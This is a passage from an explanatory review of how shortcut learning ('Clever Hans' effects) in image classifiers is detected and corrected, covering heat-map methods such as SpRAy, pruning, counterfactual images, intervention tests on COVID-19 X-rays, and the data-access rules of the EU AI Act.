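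| Noise | 85.7% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.4% |

Heat maps of clean images can contain evidence of a shortcut, even when the images belong to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say they found no obvious sign that a person could use in such maps for 3dshapes. This would explain why Adebayo and colleagues found differences between the maps but little benefit for readers.

The second classifier had studied maps from 70 networks with the very shortcut it was looking for, so its success does not mean that unknown shortcuts are easy to detect automatically. A hospital that has bought one classifier has no such collection, and could build one only for a shortcut it already suspected. The second classifier may also have picked up some other trace of how the two kinds of network were trained. The result proves that these simple pictures contain the information, but it does not give a reader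 any way to extract it.

### Removing what the user never approved

Linhardt and colleagues start from the situation in the last row of the sampling table. A company has trained a classifier that recognises horses partly by a copyright tag. The user has no access to the training data, only a small set of pictures without tags. The classifier labels these pictures correctly and the heat maps mark the horses, so the user approves it. When the user later gives it pictures of cats with copyright tags, it classifies them as horses.

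This scenario proves that a user's approval does not rule out a hidden shortcut, but it does not show how often the two occur together. The researchers created the scenario by removing every image with the artefact, and they simulated the user's approval. But they argue that it is likely to happen in practice, because many people now build on large networks trained by someone else and cannot see the training data.

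Further inspection can't help this user. Linhardt and colleagues therefore propose to weaken every part of the network that the approved images did not need. They look for new weights that keep the explanations for these images as they were, while making the network as insensitive as possible to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, this reduces to multiplying the output $a_i$ of each internal unit by a factor

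$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the unit's average squared output over the approved images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. Take $\lambda = 1$. A unit that responds to horses and has an average of 9 keeps 90% of its output. A unit that responds only to copyright tags has been silent on every approved image, so its factor is 0, and the tag can no longer affect the answer through it. The heat maps do not appear in this formula. They matter only because the user relied on them to approve the images.

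In real networks, one unit often responds to several things, such as both tags and horses' legs. An improved version, PCA-EGEM, therefore prunes combinations of units. It finds the directions in which the units' joint activity varies most over the approved images, keeps those, and weakens the rest. The user chooses the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean images by no more than a set amount. Linhardt and colleagues suggest 1% to 5%.

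They tested this by adding the artefact to all test images of every class:

- On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner of most of the 8s, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy. After pruning, the mark made almost no difference.
- On the skin images, PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on images with the patch by more than 10 percentage points, and it did so without losing accuracy on clean ones. No method removed the effect of the patch completely.
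- On the mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy on images with the grey frame.
- For film reviews, the researchers had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, the original network's accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance level. The pruned network dropped only from 90.1% to 88.8%.

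Ordinary retraining on the clean skin images barely changed accuracy on images with the patch, so removing a shortcut from the training data isn't enough to make a network unlearn it.

In another test, nobody planted the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then approved 200 images of each class for which the network was right and the heat map mainly marked the hair. After pruning the network, they compared the old and new maps on other photographs. The original network had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair, and the pruned one did so much less. The pruned network also recognised substantially more blond men and blond people wearing neckties. But it recognised fewer blond people in hats or in blurry photographs, where the hair is harder to see and the original network had relied on weaker clues.

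That last result shows a drawback of pruning, which cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is missing from the approved images. The fewer images the user has, the more useful features it is likely to remove. Pruning also depends on the user's judgement. If the user overlooks the artefact in an approved image, the units that respond to it are active and the formula preserves them. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that users could make such mistakes because they are inattentive, are unfamiliar with heat maps or have too many maps to check.

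### Classifiers trained to have reassuring maps

Developers can also train a network so that its heat maps are more likely to match what readers expect. In explanation-guided learning, someone marks the parts of the training images that the network should use as evidence, and training penalises the network when its heat maps highlight other areas. Developers hope the network will then use the marked evidence.

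Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this hope on pictures of clothes pasted onto unrelated photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. Penalising the maps increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the class improved by at most 1.6 points on average. The two figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but Dembinsky and colleagues had tuned each method for accuracy on exactly those pictures, which should have favoured the accuracy result.

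Training the network on the clothes with the background removed worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. It helped most against the coloured square and strong background shortcuts, and less against the tint, which also covers the clothes. Although this method did the most to change what the network used, another method improved the maps more.

In one case, a combined method made a network trained on images with the corner square more accurate and less dependent on the square, and its maps highlighted the clothes much more. Yet the maps became less faithful by the researchers' measure. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothes more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. The untreated network's maps could be highly faithful because they marked the square, which that network relied on. A buyer comparing the two networks' maps would be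 right to prefer the treated network here, but would overestimate how much its reliance on the shortcut had fallen.

### Searching without a suspect

Several recent methods are designed to find shortcuts that nobody has yet identified. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate a given class, so an artefact can appear even if the user's pictures lack it. For the class "dog sled" in one widely used kind of network, none of the five most important features included a sled.

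*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes a real picture just enough to reverse the classifier's answer. A person then says whether the change affected the proper feature. Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on the fact that most blond people in its training data are women. The program may turn a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier no longer calls the person blond. Anyone can see that the hair has stayed the same, even if they had not suspected that gender mattered. The program then adds the picture to the training data with the correct label.

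Bender and colleagues argue that attribution maps miss several kinds of shortcut, such as an object's size, a picture's colour profile or the absence of a feature. The handwritten 3 shows, however, that a map can sometimes mark an absence. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods, this approach was the most consistently effective, but both of them helped develop it.

Other programs look for shortcuts without a person having to guess them first. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent lists hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, tests them in experiments and revises the list. Its instructions name common candidates, including setting, demographic group, lighting and camera angle, so it starts with some assumptions. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that match images with text, and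 needs neither labels nor a defined task. In one model, the query "person" retrieved pictures of Asian people and of smiling people disproportionately often. Of 15 associations that the researchers could check on a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

Some new methods for finding shortcuts don't address unknown ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines heat maps with influential training examples. It tests this method by putting a coloured patch on pictures of dogs, and the test pictures it uses to reveal the shortcut also carry the patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that grouping heat maps for a person to inspect can hide shortcuts that change position or occur in only some images. Its method locates such shortcuts, but the user must first specify which sensitive attribute, such as a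 patient's sex, they might be connected with.

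## What access to the training data lets a reader check

When a heat map highlights a hospital tag, a reader with access to the training data can check how many other training images have a tag and which labels those images carry, which the heat map cannot show. Researchers discovered the best-known Clever Hans classifier, which recognised horses by a photographer's tag, by first looking at a heat map and then checking the training data.

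### The horse and the tag, step by step

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small visual patterns in eight regions of the picture and combines the summaries with a linear rule. They were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6% and 80.5% respectively on the benchmark's usual measure.

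In heat maps of one photograph of a horse, layer-wise relevance propagation mostly marked the horse and its rider for a neural network. For a Fisher vector classifier, it marked the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag.

At this point the researchers had only a guess. Maps for Fisher vector classifiers are coarse because the procedure spreads each score evenly over a whole patch, so the high scores might have come from something next to the tag. There is also the later finding by Clark and colleagues that heat maps highlight watermarks even for networks that never learned to use them. Comparing the two maps doesn't settle the matter, since the researchers used different versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for the two classifiers. They therefore went on to the dataset and then to the pictures themselves:

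| Step | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a heat map | The corner with the tag got high scores | Whether the classifier really used the tag |
| Search the dataset | About a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, and the tags were distinctive of horses | Whether the classifier had learned this |
| Cut the tag out of a horse picture | The classifier no longer found a horse | Whether a tag would be enough without a horse |
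| Paste the tag onto a picture of a sports car | The answer changed from "car" to "horse" | How much the tag mattered across the whole class |

Cutting out the tag also damages the picture a little, but the neural network served as a control. Its output and heat map stayed practically the same, so the damage is unlikely to explain the other classifier's failure. The green meadow under the car may have made "horse" easier to trigger, but that classifier did not label the same car on the same meadow a horse without the tag.

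To see how much the tag mattered overall, the researchers split the horse pictures in the test set into those with a tag and those without. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network's results.

None of these later results depends on the heat map being faithful. If Clark and colleagues are right that a map might have marked the tag whether or not the classifier used it, then the map pointed to the tag by luck, but the classifier did use it.

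### Counting a feature in every class

The second step in the table is a check that anyone with the training data can make. The reader names the highlighted feature and counts how often it occurs in each class. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of horses and 9,500 of other things, and a heat map has highlighted a tag. These are two invented sets of counts:

| | Horse pictures with a tag | Other pictures with a tag | Share of tagged pictures that show horses |
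|---|---|---|---|
| Tag is a shortcut | 100 of 500 (20%) | 19 of 9,500 (0.2%) | 100 of 119 (84%) |
| Tag is evenly spread | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1,900 of 9,500 (20%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |

A reader who looked only at the horses would find a tag on a fifth of them in both cases. The difference lies in the other classes. Bayes' rule shows how much the tag reveals about the label:

$$\frac{P(\text{horse}\mid\text{tag})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{tag})} = \frac{P(\text{tag}\mid\text{horse})}{P(\text{tag}\mid\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{horse})}{P(\text{other})}$$

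If we ignore the tag, the odds that a picture shows a horse are 1 to 19 in both datasets. In the first, the tag is 100 times as common on horse pictures as on others, so seeing it raises the odds to about 5 to 1. In the second, the tag is equally common on both, so the odds stay at 1 to 19. There, the tag by itself can't help a classifier recognize horses, so a heat map that highlights it may well be a false alarm.

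The count shows what a classifier could have learned, but the classifier may not have learned it. For each of the ten handwritten digits, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained a network on pictures in which 20% of that digit's examples had a distinctive colour and all the other pictures were white. The colour was a perfect shortcut in all ten cases, because only one digit was ever coloured. When the researchers then coloured all the test pictures, the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s strongly tended to answer with that digit, whatever the picture showed. The networks trained with coloured 2s or 4s had barely learned the shortcut, if at all.

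An even count across the classes doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a feature either, because the classifier may use it as a suppressor, like the empty corner of the X-ray.

In ImageNet, Anders and colleagues found a real example of a feature that many classes share, a trading website's watermark that appears on pictures of cartons and in many other classes. Accuracy changed little when they pasted the watermark onto every test picture, but it collapsed when they pasted on the outlines of jigsaw pieces, which are typical of one class. The comparison is confounded, because the watermark is small and sits at the bottom right, where the training procedure may often have cropped it off.

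Developers can also use the count to repair a classifier by adding the feature to the other classes until it is evenly spread. In the experiment with digits, some networks were right only about 10% of the time when every test picture was coloured. Anders and colleagues continued training with 20% of the pictures of each digit coloured, and all the networks then did almost as well on coloured pictures as on the normal test set.

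### Grouping heat maps to find a feature nobody has named

Someone has to notice a feature before they can count it. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to help people notice features. It sorts the heat maps for a whole class into groups, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of separate maps.

The program first computes a heat map for every picture in the class. It then shrinks the maps to the same small size, 20 by 20 cells in the original study. Next it links each map to the maps most similar to it:

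$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if map } i \text{ or map } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of the other} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, from these links, where $W$ contains the values $w_{ij}$ and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of $L$ (characteristic numbers of a square matrix) show how many groups there are, because each group with no link to the rest contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero.

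Take four maps, of which the first two are linked to each other and so are the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The second is no longer zero, but there is still a large jump after it, called an eigengap. SpRAy looks for such jumps, and a person then inspects the groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

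Grouping the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for the horse photographs produced four groups. The maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events. The remaining two groups both marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs instead of the maps did not produce this division, because similar-looking scenes ended up together whether or not they had a tag. The neural network's maps for horses formed a single group. The data and heat maps together therefore showed these patterns more clearly than the photographs alone or a handful of maps would have.

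### The padding that people had missed

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the better classifier. Researchers had inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes showed unusually large gaps, and one small group of maps marked the top and bottom edges of the picture.

These edges were not in the original photographs. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had extended each photograph by copying the pixels along its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips above and below, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

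Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by making the pictures square in other ways. Filling the strips with random noise reduced the aeroplane score most. Filling them with a random plain colour reduced it less, and filling them with sky blue reduced it much less still. Pictures of other things also got higher aeroplane scores with suitable plain strips than with mirrored or cropped edges. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides.

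Most of the network's evidence still came from the aeroplane rather than the strips. But Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might falsely detect many aeroplanes if someone used it with a camera pointed at the sky.

An auditor with only the original photographs would have found no strips to count. A reader checking for this kind of shortcut needs the images exactly as they entered the network, or the software that prepared them.

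### From 20 classes to 1,000

ImageNet has too many classes for a person to compare their eigenvalues one by one, so Anders and colleagues scored each class by how clearly its heat maps fall into separate groups. They compared the distance between groups with the spread inside them, and averaged the result over several ways of dividing up the maps. A person then starts with the highest-scoring classes.

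To test the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained a likely shortcut. A high score was a strong sign of a shortcut, but a few of the 20 lowest-scoring classes also contained a likely one.

The search found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl), and Chinese characters across pictures of cartons. The class "laptop" scored highest because of a large group of nearly identical pictures. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were just similar pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks. A program that reported only the most distinct group would have raised a false alarm and missed the shortcut.

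SpRAy also made mistakes on the coloured digits, where the right answer was known. It gave no sign of a problem for the 8s, although that network often mistook coloured digits for 8s. It gave a strong warning for the 1s, although the colour misled that network comparatively little.

Software that doesn't use heat maps has even more difficulty detecting shortcuts. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues put a small grey square on a quarter of the aeroplanes in a collection of small photographs. They then applied an existing method that examines the network's internal activity to find odd pictures within a class. It did barely better than chance, but it worked perfectly when they put the square on pictures of other things and labelled these as aeroplanes. An aeroplane with a grey square still looks like an aeroplane, so it doesn't stand out in its class as a mislabelled frog does.

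### Retraining on altered brain scans

A reader with the training data can also remove a suspected feature from every image, train a new network and see whether it does worse. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did this for Alzheimer's disease in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*. (Oskar Pfungst was the psychologist who worked out how the horse Clever Hans got its answers.) They used 990 MRI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from a widely used research collection.

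The disease changes the contrast between grey and white matter in the brain, and it also makes the brain shrink. The researchers wanted to know which of these a network uses. They turned the scans into pure black and white at three different brightness thresholds, which removes the fine differences in tissue and leaves mainly shapes. They did this both for scans of the whole head and for scans from which software had removed everything except the brain, a common preparation called skull stripping. With the unaltered versions, this made eight sets of images. The table gives the average accuracy of networks trained and tested on each:

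| Images | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Once the skull was gone, removing the tissue contrast made little difference. Even the low threshold, which leaves little more than the brain's filled-in outline, gave 78.1%. In the heat maps for the unaltered brain-only scans, most of the score also fell along the edge of the brain, where skull stripping creates a sharp boundary against a black background. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and shape, and partly on edges that the preparation introduces. They call this a Clever Hans effect.

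The accuracy figures prove that shape is enough to reach this accuracy, but not that the network trained on grey images used shape, because a new network can learn to use whatever information is left. To test whether it did, the researchers compared the heat maps of the two kinds of network, but the maps were only moderately similar. The correlations for the brain-only versions were between 0.51 and 0.58, and the regions containing the top 40% of the scores overlapped by at most 31%.

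It is also debatable whether this is a shortcut. Shrinkage of the brain is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already measure it. A network that detects shrinkage may be useful, although anyone who thought it had found subtle changes in the tissue would be wrong. It would be more worrying if the network depended on how one program removes the skull from the scan, because another hospital may use a different program. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of shrinkage and skull removal, since both change the outline of the brain.

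This kind of check takes a lot of computation. The researchers ran 30 training sessions for each of the eight sets of images, or 240 in all. A hospital that has the finished classifier but not the training data could not run any of them.

### Classifiers built on data that their makers have never seen

Many developers start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else trained on a huge, general collection of images, and add a small classifier on top. They know which images they trained the classifier on, but often don't know which ones the foundation model was trained on.

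Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, showed how a classifier built on a foundation model can inherit a shortcut. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a public collection made during the COVID-19 pandemic. They built a COVID-19 classifier using PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over people with and without the disease, was 88.6%.

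Despite that figure, the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the people in the pandemic collection who did not have it. It was right about every X-ray from the older collection, all of which were negative. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that anyone who did not know, or did not look at, which collection each X-ray came from could easily have missed these false positives. Access to the images would therefore not have been enough without a record of their sources.

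The researchers found the probable cause without that record. They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It scores pairs of regions, one from each image. For two X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text printed on both.

They then examined three general foundation models. One of them, CLIP, learned by matching pictures to their captions. The other two, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, learned to recognise that two different crops come from the same picture. CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of both photographs. For pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish. The table shows how well classifiers built on these models did before and after the researchers made the misleading feature useless:

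| Task and model | Original pictures | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| Types of truck, CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% (logo on every picture) |
| Types of fish, SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% (only pictures with people, classes balanced) |
| Types of fish, BarlowTwins | 83.1% | 75.6% (only pictures with people, classes balanced) |

The drops are modest, so the classifiers must also have used proper features. But the drops show that the similarities in the heat maps had practical consequences.

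Seeing the foundation model's training data might not have helped much. That data has no labels for trucks or fish, so a reader couldn't count how often logos or people appear in each class. Kauffmann and colleagues also blame the training methods more than the data. Text and faces are useful for matching pictures to captions, and a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops of it, so the models learn to represent these features strongly. A developer can still count features in the smaller, labelled dataset, which may reveal a link between people and a certain fish. But if the foundation model hardly represents the fish, even a weak link can become a shortcut.

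### Who can see the data

Few of the people who rely on a classifier can make any of these checks. In practice, access usually looks something like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training images, labels, sources and preparation software, though often not the data behind a foundation model | Counts, groups of heat maps, retraining |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Anything from a few samples to the full set of checks |
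| Public authority | Documents and data that the law entitles it to | Counts, and more if it has staff who can run the classifier |
| Hospital or other user | Instructions, the finished classifier and its own images | Counts in its own images, and the effect of changing an input |
| Patient | Usually just the result | Very little |

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical ones. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must include, where appropriate, relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. This gives a hospital only a description of the data, so it might learn that the X-rays came from four hospitals but could not count how many of the pneumonia cases had a tag.

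Article 14 requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available tools for interpretation, and to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much if they cannot tell a good heat map from a misleading one. A developer could go further than the law requires and show users similar training images, which helped people judge ImageNet labels but not dog breeds.

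*Article 74*, as adopted by the EU in 2024, goes furthest by giving market surveillance authorities full access, including remotely, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, as far as their tasks require. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have not settled the question. An authority could therefore count tags, but it would also need the preparation software to find something like the blue strips.

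The EU's 2026 regulation amending the Act, available on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged, but these articles do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. For some products, the Commission may also limit these requirements where other EU law protects people at least as well.

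Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the Act's article on dates, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But authorities have little to check the data against until the rules for high-risk systems are in force, so their right of access will probably have little effect before the end of 2027. Technical standards are also late, and by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those they were preparing for high-risk systems.

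### Reasons to keep the data closed

Medical images and records are private, and removing names does not always prevent someone from identifying a patient. This problem is most serious for the shortcuts that matter most, such as relying on patients' ethnicity, because checking for that requires knowing the ethnicity of the patients in each class. The amended Act allows developers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Developers must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. These rules protect patients, but they also mean that an outside auditor cannot get the same data from the developer and repeat the check.

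Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Collecting and labelling images is expensive, and a competitor with a copy of the dataset could avoid that cost. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk when the reader is a public authority, which the Act obliges to protect trade secrets. A developer can also let an auditor run counts on the developer's computers without handing over a copy, but the auditor then has to trust that the dataset there is the one used for training.

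Once someone has named a feature, a reader can estimate how common it is from a random sample, even when the dataset is very large. If a fifth of a class has a tag, 200 random pictures from that class will usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points. A dataset's size does make it hard to notice a feature that nobody has named, especially a rare one. At two seconds per picture, a person would need about 14 working weeks to look through a million images, and Anders and colleagues call manual inspection of today's datasets hopeless.

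### What the data leave to judgement

Researchers had complete access to the public PASCAL photographs and used them for years before anyone noticed the horse tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the people who checked the pictures focused on the horses because experience had taught them that the horses mattered. The heat map helped by drawing attention to a corner that a person would have ignored.

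SpRAy can group 30 heat maps, but a person still has to recognise what they have in common, such as a tag that all of them mark. Anders and colleagues also tested their ranking against their own judgements of which classes contained a likely shortcut, which they acknowledge were subjective.

The hurdles show why a reader cannot tell from counts alone whether a feature is proper evidence or a shortcut. Hurdles were common in the horse pictures because many of these came from riding events, and the Fisher vector classifier used them much as it used the tag. Like the background in the bird pictures, a hurdle may be proper evidence for one task and a shortcut for another, even though the counts are the same for both tasks.

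## Checks that do not rest on one person's reading

A radiologist who sees a hospital tag highlighted on a heat map can turn that impression into a claim about the classifier's output, such as "adding this tag raises the pneumonia score more than adding another patch of the same size". Anyone with the classifier and some X-rays can check the claim, and two people who disagree about the heat map will get the same numbers if they run the same test. They still have to choose what to test and decide what the result means.

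### Swapping markers between X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, so the networks could have used any difference between the sources as a shortcut.

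Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the shoulders, the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which show which side of the patient is which. Clark and colleagues' watermark results suggest that such highlights are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers therefore swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and measured the change in the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability of COVID-19.

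Pasting anything into an image can disturb a network, so they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

They tested the shoulders in a similar way, by moving them to the top corners of a COVID-19-negative X-ray, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive X-rays. The last column of the table below follows from the reported p-values.

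| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative X-ray put on the positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive X-ray put on the negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

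This is strong evidence that the markers and shoulders affected the output for these X-rays. But the figures come from single examples, so they don't show how much the markers mattered across the dataset.

An intervention test like this requires a running copy of the classifier and a feature that someone already suspects and can change without changing much else. A marker is easy to cut out and paste, but it is hard to do the same with skin texture. The test also needs a fair control. Random patches control for the damage that pasting does, but most of them contain no lettering, so they cannot show whether the network responded to this style of marker or to any bright letter.

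### What a new hospital can reveal

DeGrave and colleagues also tested their networks on X-rays from a different source, the Valencia region of Spain. They measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with COVID-19 above a random one without it. A fuller account of the study, DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports a chance of about 0.99 for new X-rays from the training sources and between 0.70 and 0.76 for X-rays from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. All ten network designs in the study performed worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

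Such a drop could have other causes. For example, X-rays in publications may show unusually clear signs of disease, which would make the Spanish ones harder to classify. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks did no better. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the others did not help either, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

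An external test can show that a classifier learned something that does not transfer, but it cannot identify what. Good external results do not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at the new hospital. The difference in shoulder position existed in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray had passed through the patient from front or back, at hospitals they had not seen. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier that uses it will pass the test.

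Researchers can also search the data for a particular shortcut without looking at heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers called detectives, each of which responds to one property, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in one widely used public collection and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts for which no detective was built.

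### Generated images and two dermatologists

Researchers can test features that are hard to cut and paste with a program that generates altered images. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers this way, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to turn a photograph into two similar versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The differences between the two versions show what affected the classifier's output.

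Physicians then had to put these differences into words. After they had discarded images with visible flaws, two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they decided:

- which version looked more like melanoma;
- which attributes differed between the two, in their own words instead of from a fixed list;
- which version showed more of each attribute.

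The researchers combined these answers across thousands of images. They linked an attribute to malignant predictions if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and used the opposite rule for benign predictions.

The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and pinkness. Many of these differences are spread across the image or overlap, so a heat map would probably not have revealed them.

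To check one of these findings without the generator, DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images. Pinker images moved the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the dermatologists' answers had suggested. Findings about most of the other attributes have not been confirmed this way, because no existing technique could reliably change those attributes one at a time.

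The dermatologists could record only what they noticed and could describe, so the results may miss subtle changes that strongly affect a classifier. The researchers acknowledge that human biases could hide patterns specific to AI. The generator's changes could also make it unclear what the classifier responded to. For example, the generator often darkened the surrounding skin in the malignant version, which might mean that the classifier responded to skin tone, lighting, or both.

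*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* checked its generated changes to tumour images with three further classifiers, whose outputs moved in the intended direction as the changes grew. This makes it less likely that the generator exploited a quirk of one network, but classifiers trained on the same images can rely on the same shortcut.

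### Comparing rankings across a dataset

OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replaces a person's impression of many heat maps with a statistical test. Suppose someone suspects that a classifier for fluid around the lungs relies on signs of the patient's sex. The test has five steps:

1. Train two more networks on the same kind of images. One predicts the patient's sex. The other, the baseline, predicts fluid, but its training data contain similar proportions of men and women with and without fluid.
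2. Compute heat maps for all three networks on the same test images, divide every map into the same blocks, and average the scores in each block.
3. Rank the blocks in each image by importance, then take each block's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the suspected classifier's ranking matches the sex network's, beyond what both have in common with the baseline.
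5. Shuffle the blocks 10,000 times and count how often chance produces an equally strong match.

The fourth step uses a partial correlation. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the tested classifier and the sex network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the baseline, then

$$r_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

For instance, with invented values of 0.8 for $r_{TS}$ and 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two correlations, the partial correlation is about 0.76. If $r_{TS}$ were 0.2, the partial correlation would be zero, because the similarity to the baseline would fully account for the match.

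The researchers tested OSCAR on classifiers they had deliberately biased. In 10,000 photographs of faces, all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. They skewed chest X-rays and brain scans by sex in a similar way. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When they raised the share of exceptions in steps to 40%, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

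OSCAR also distinguishes between the information a network contains and the information it uses. A simple program could predict a person's sex from the internal features of the balanced baseline almost as well as from those of the biased classifier, even though the baseline did much better on the rare combinations of sex and label.

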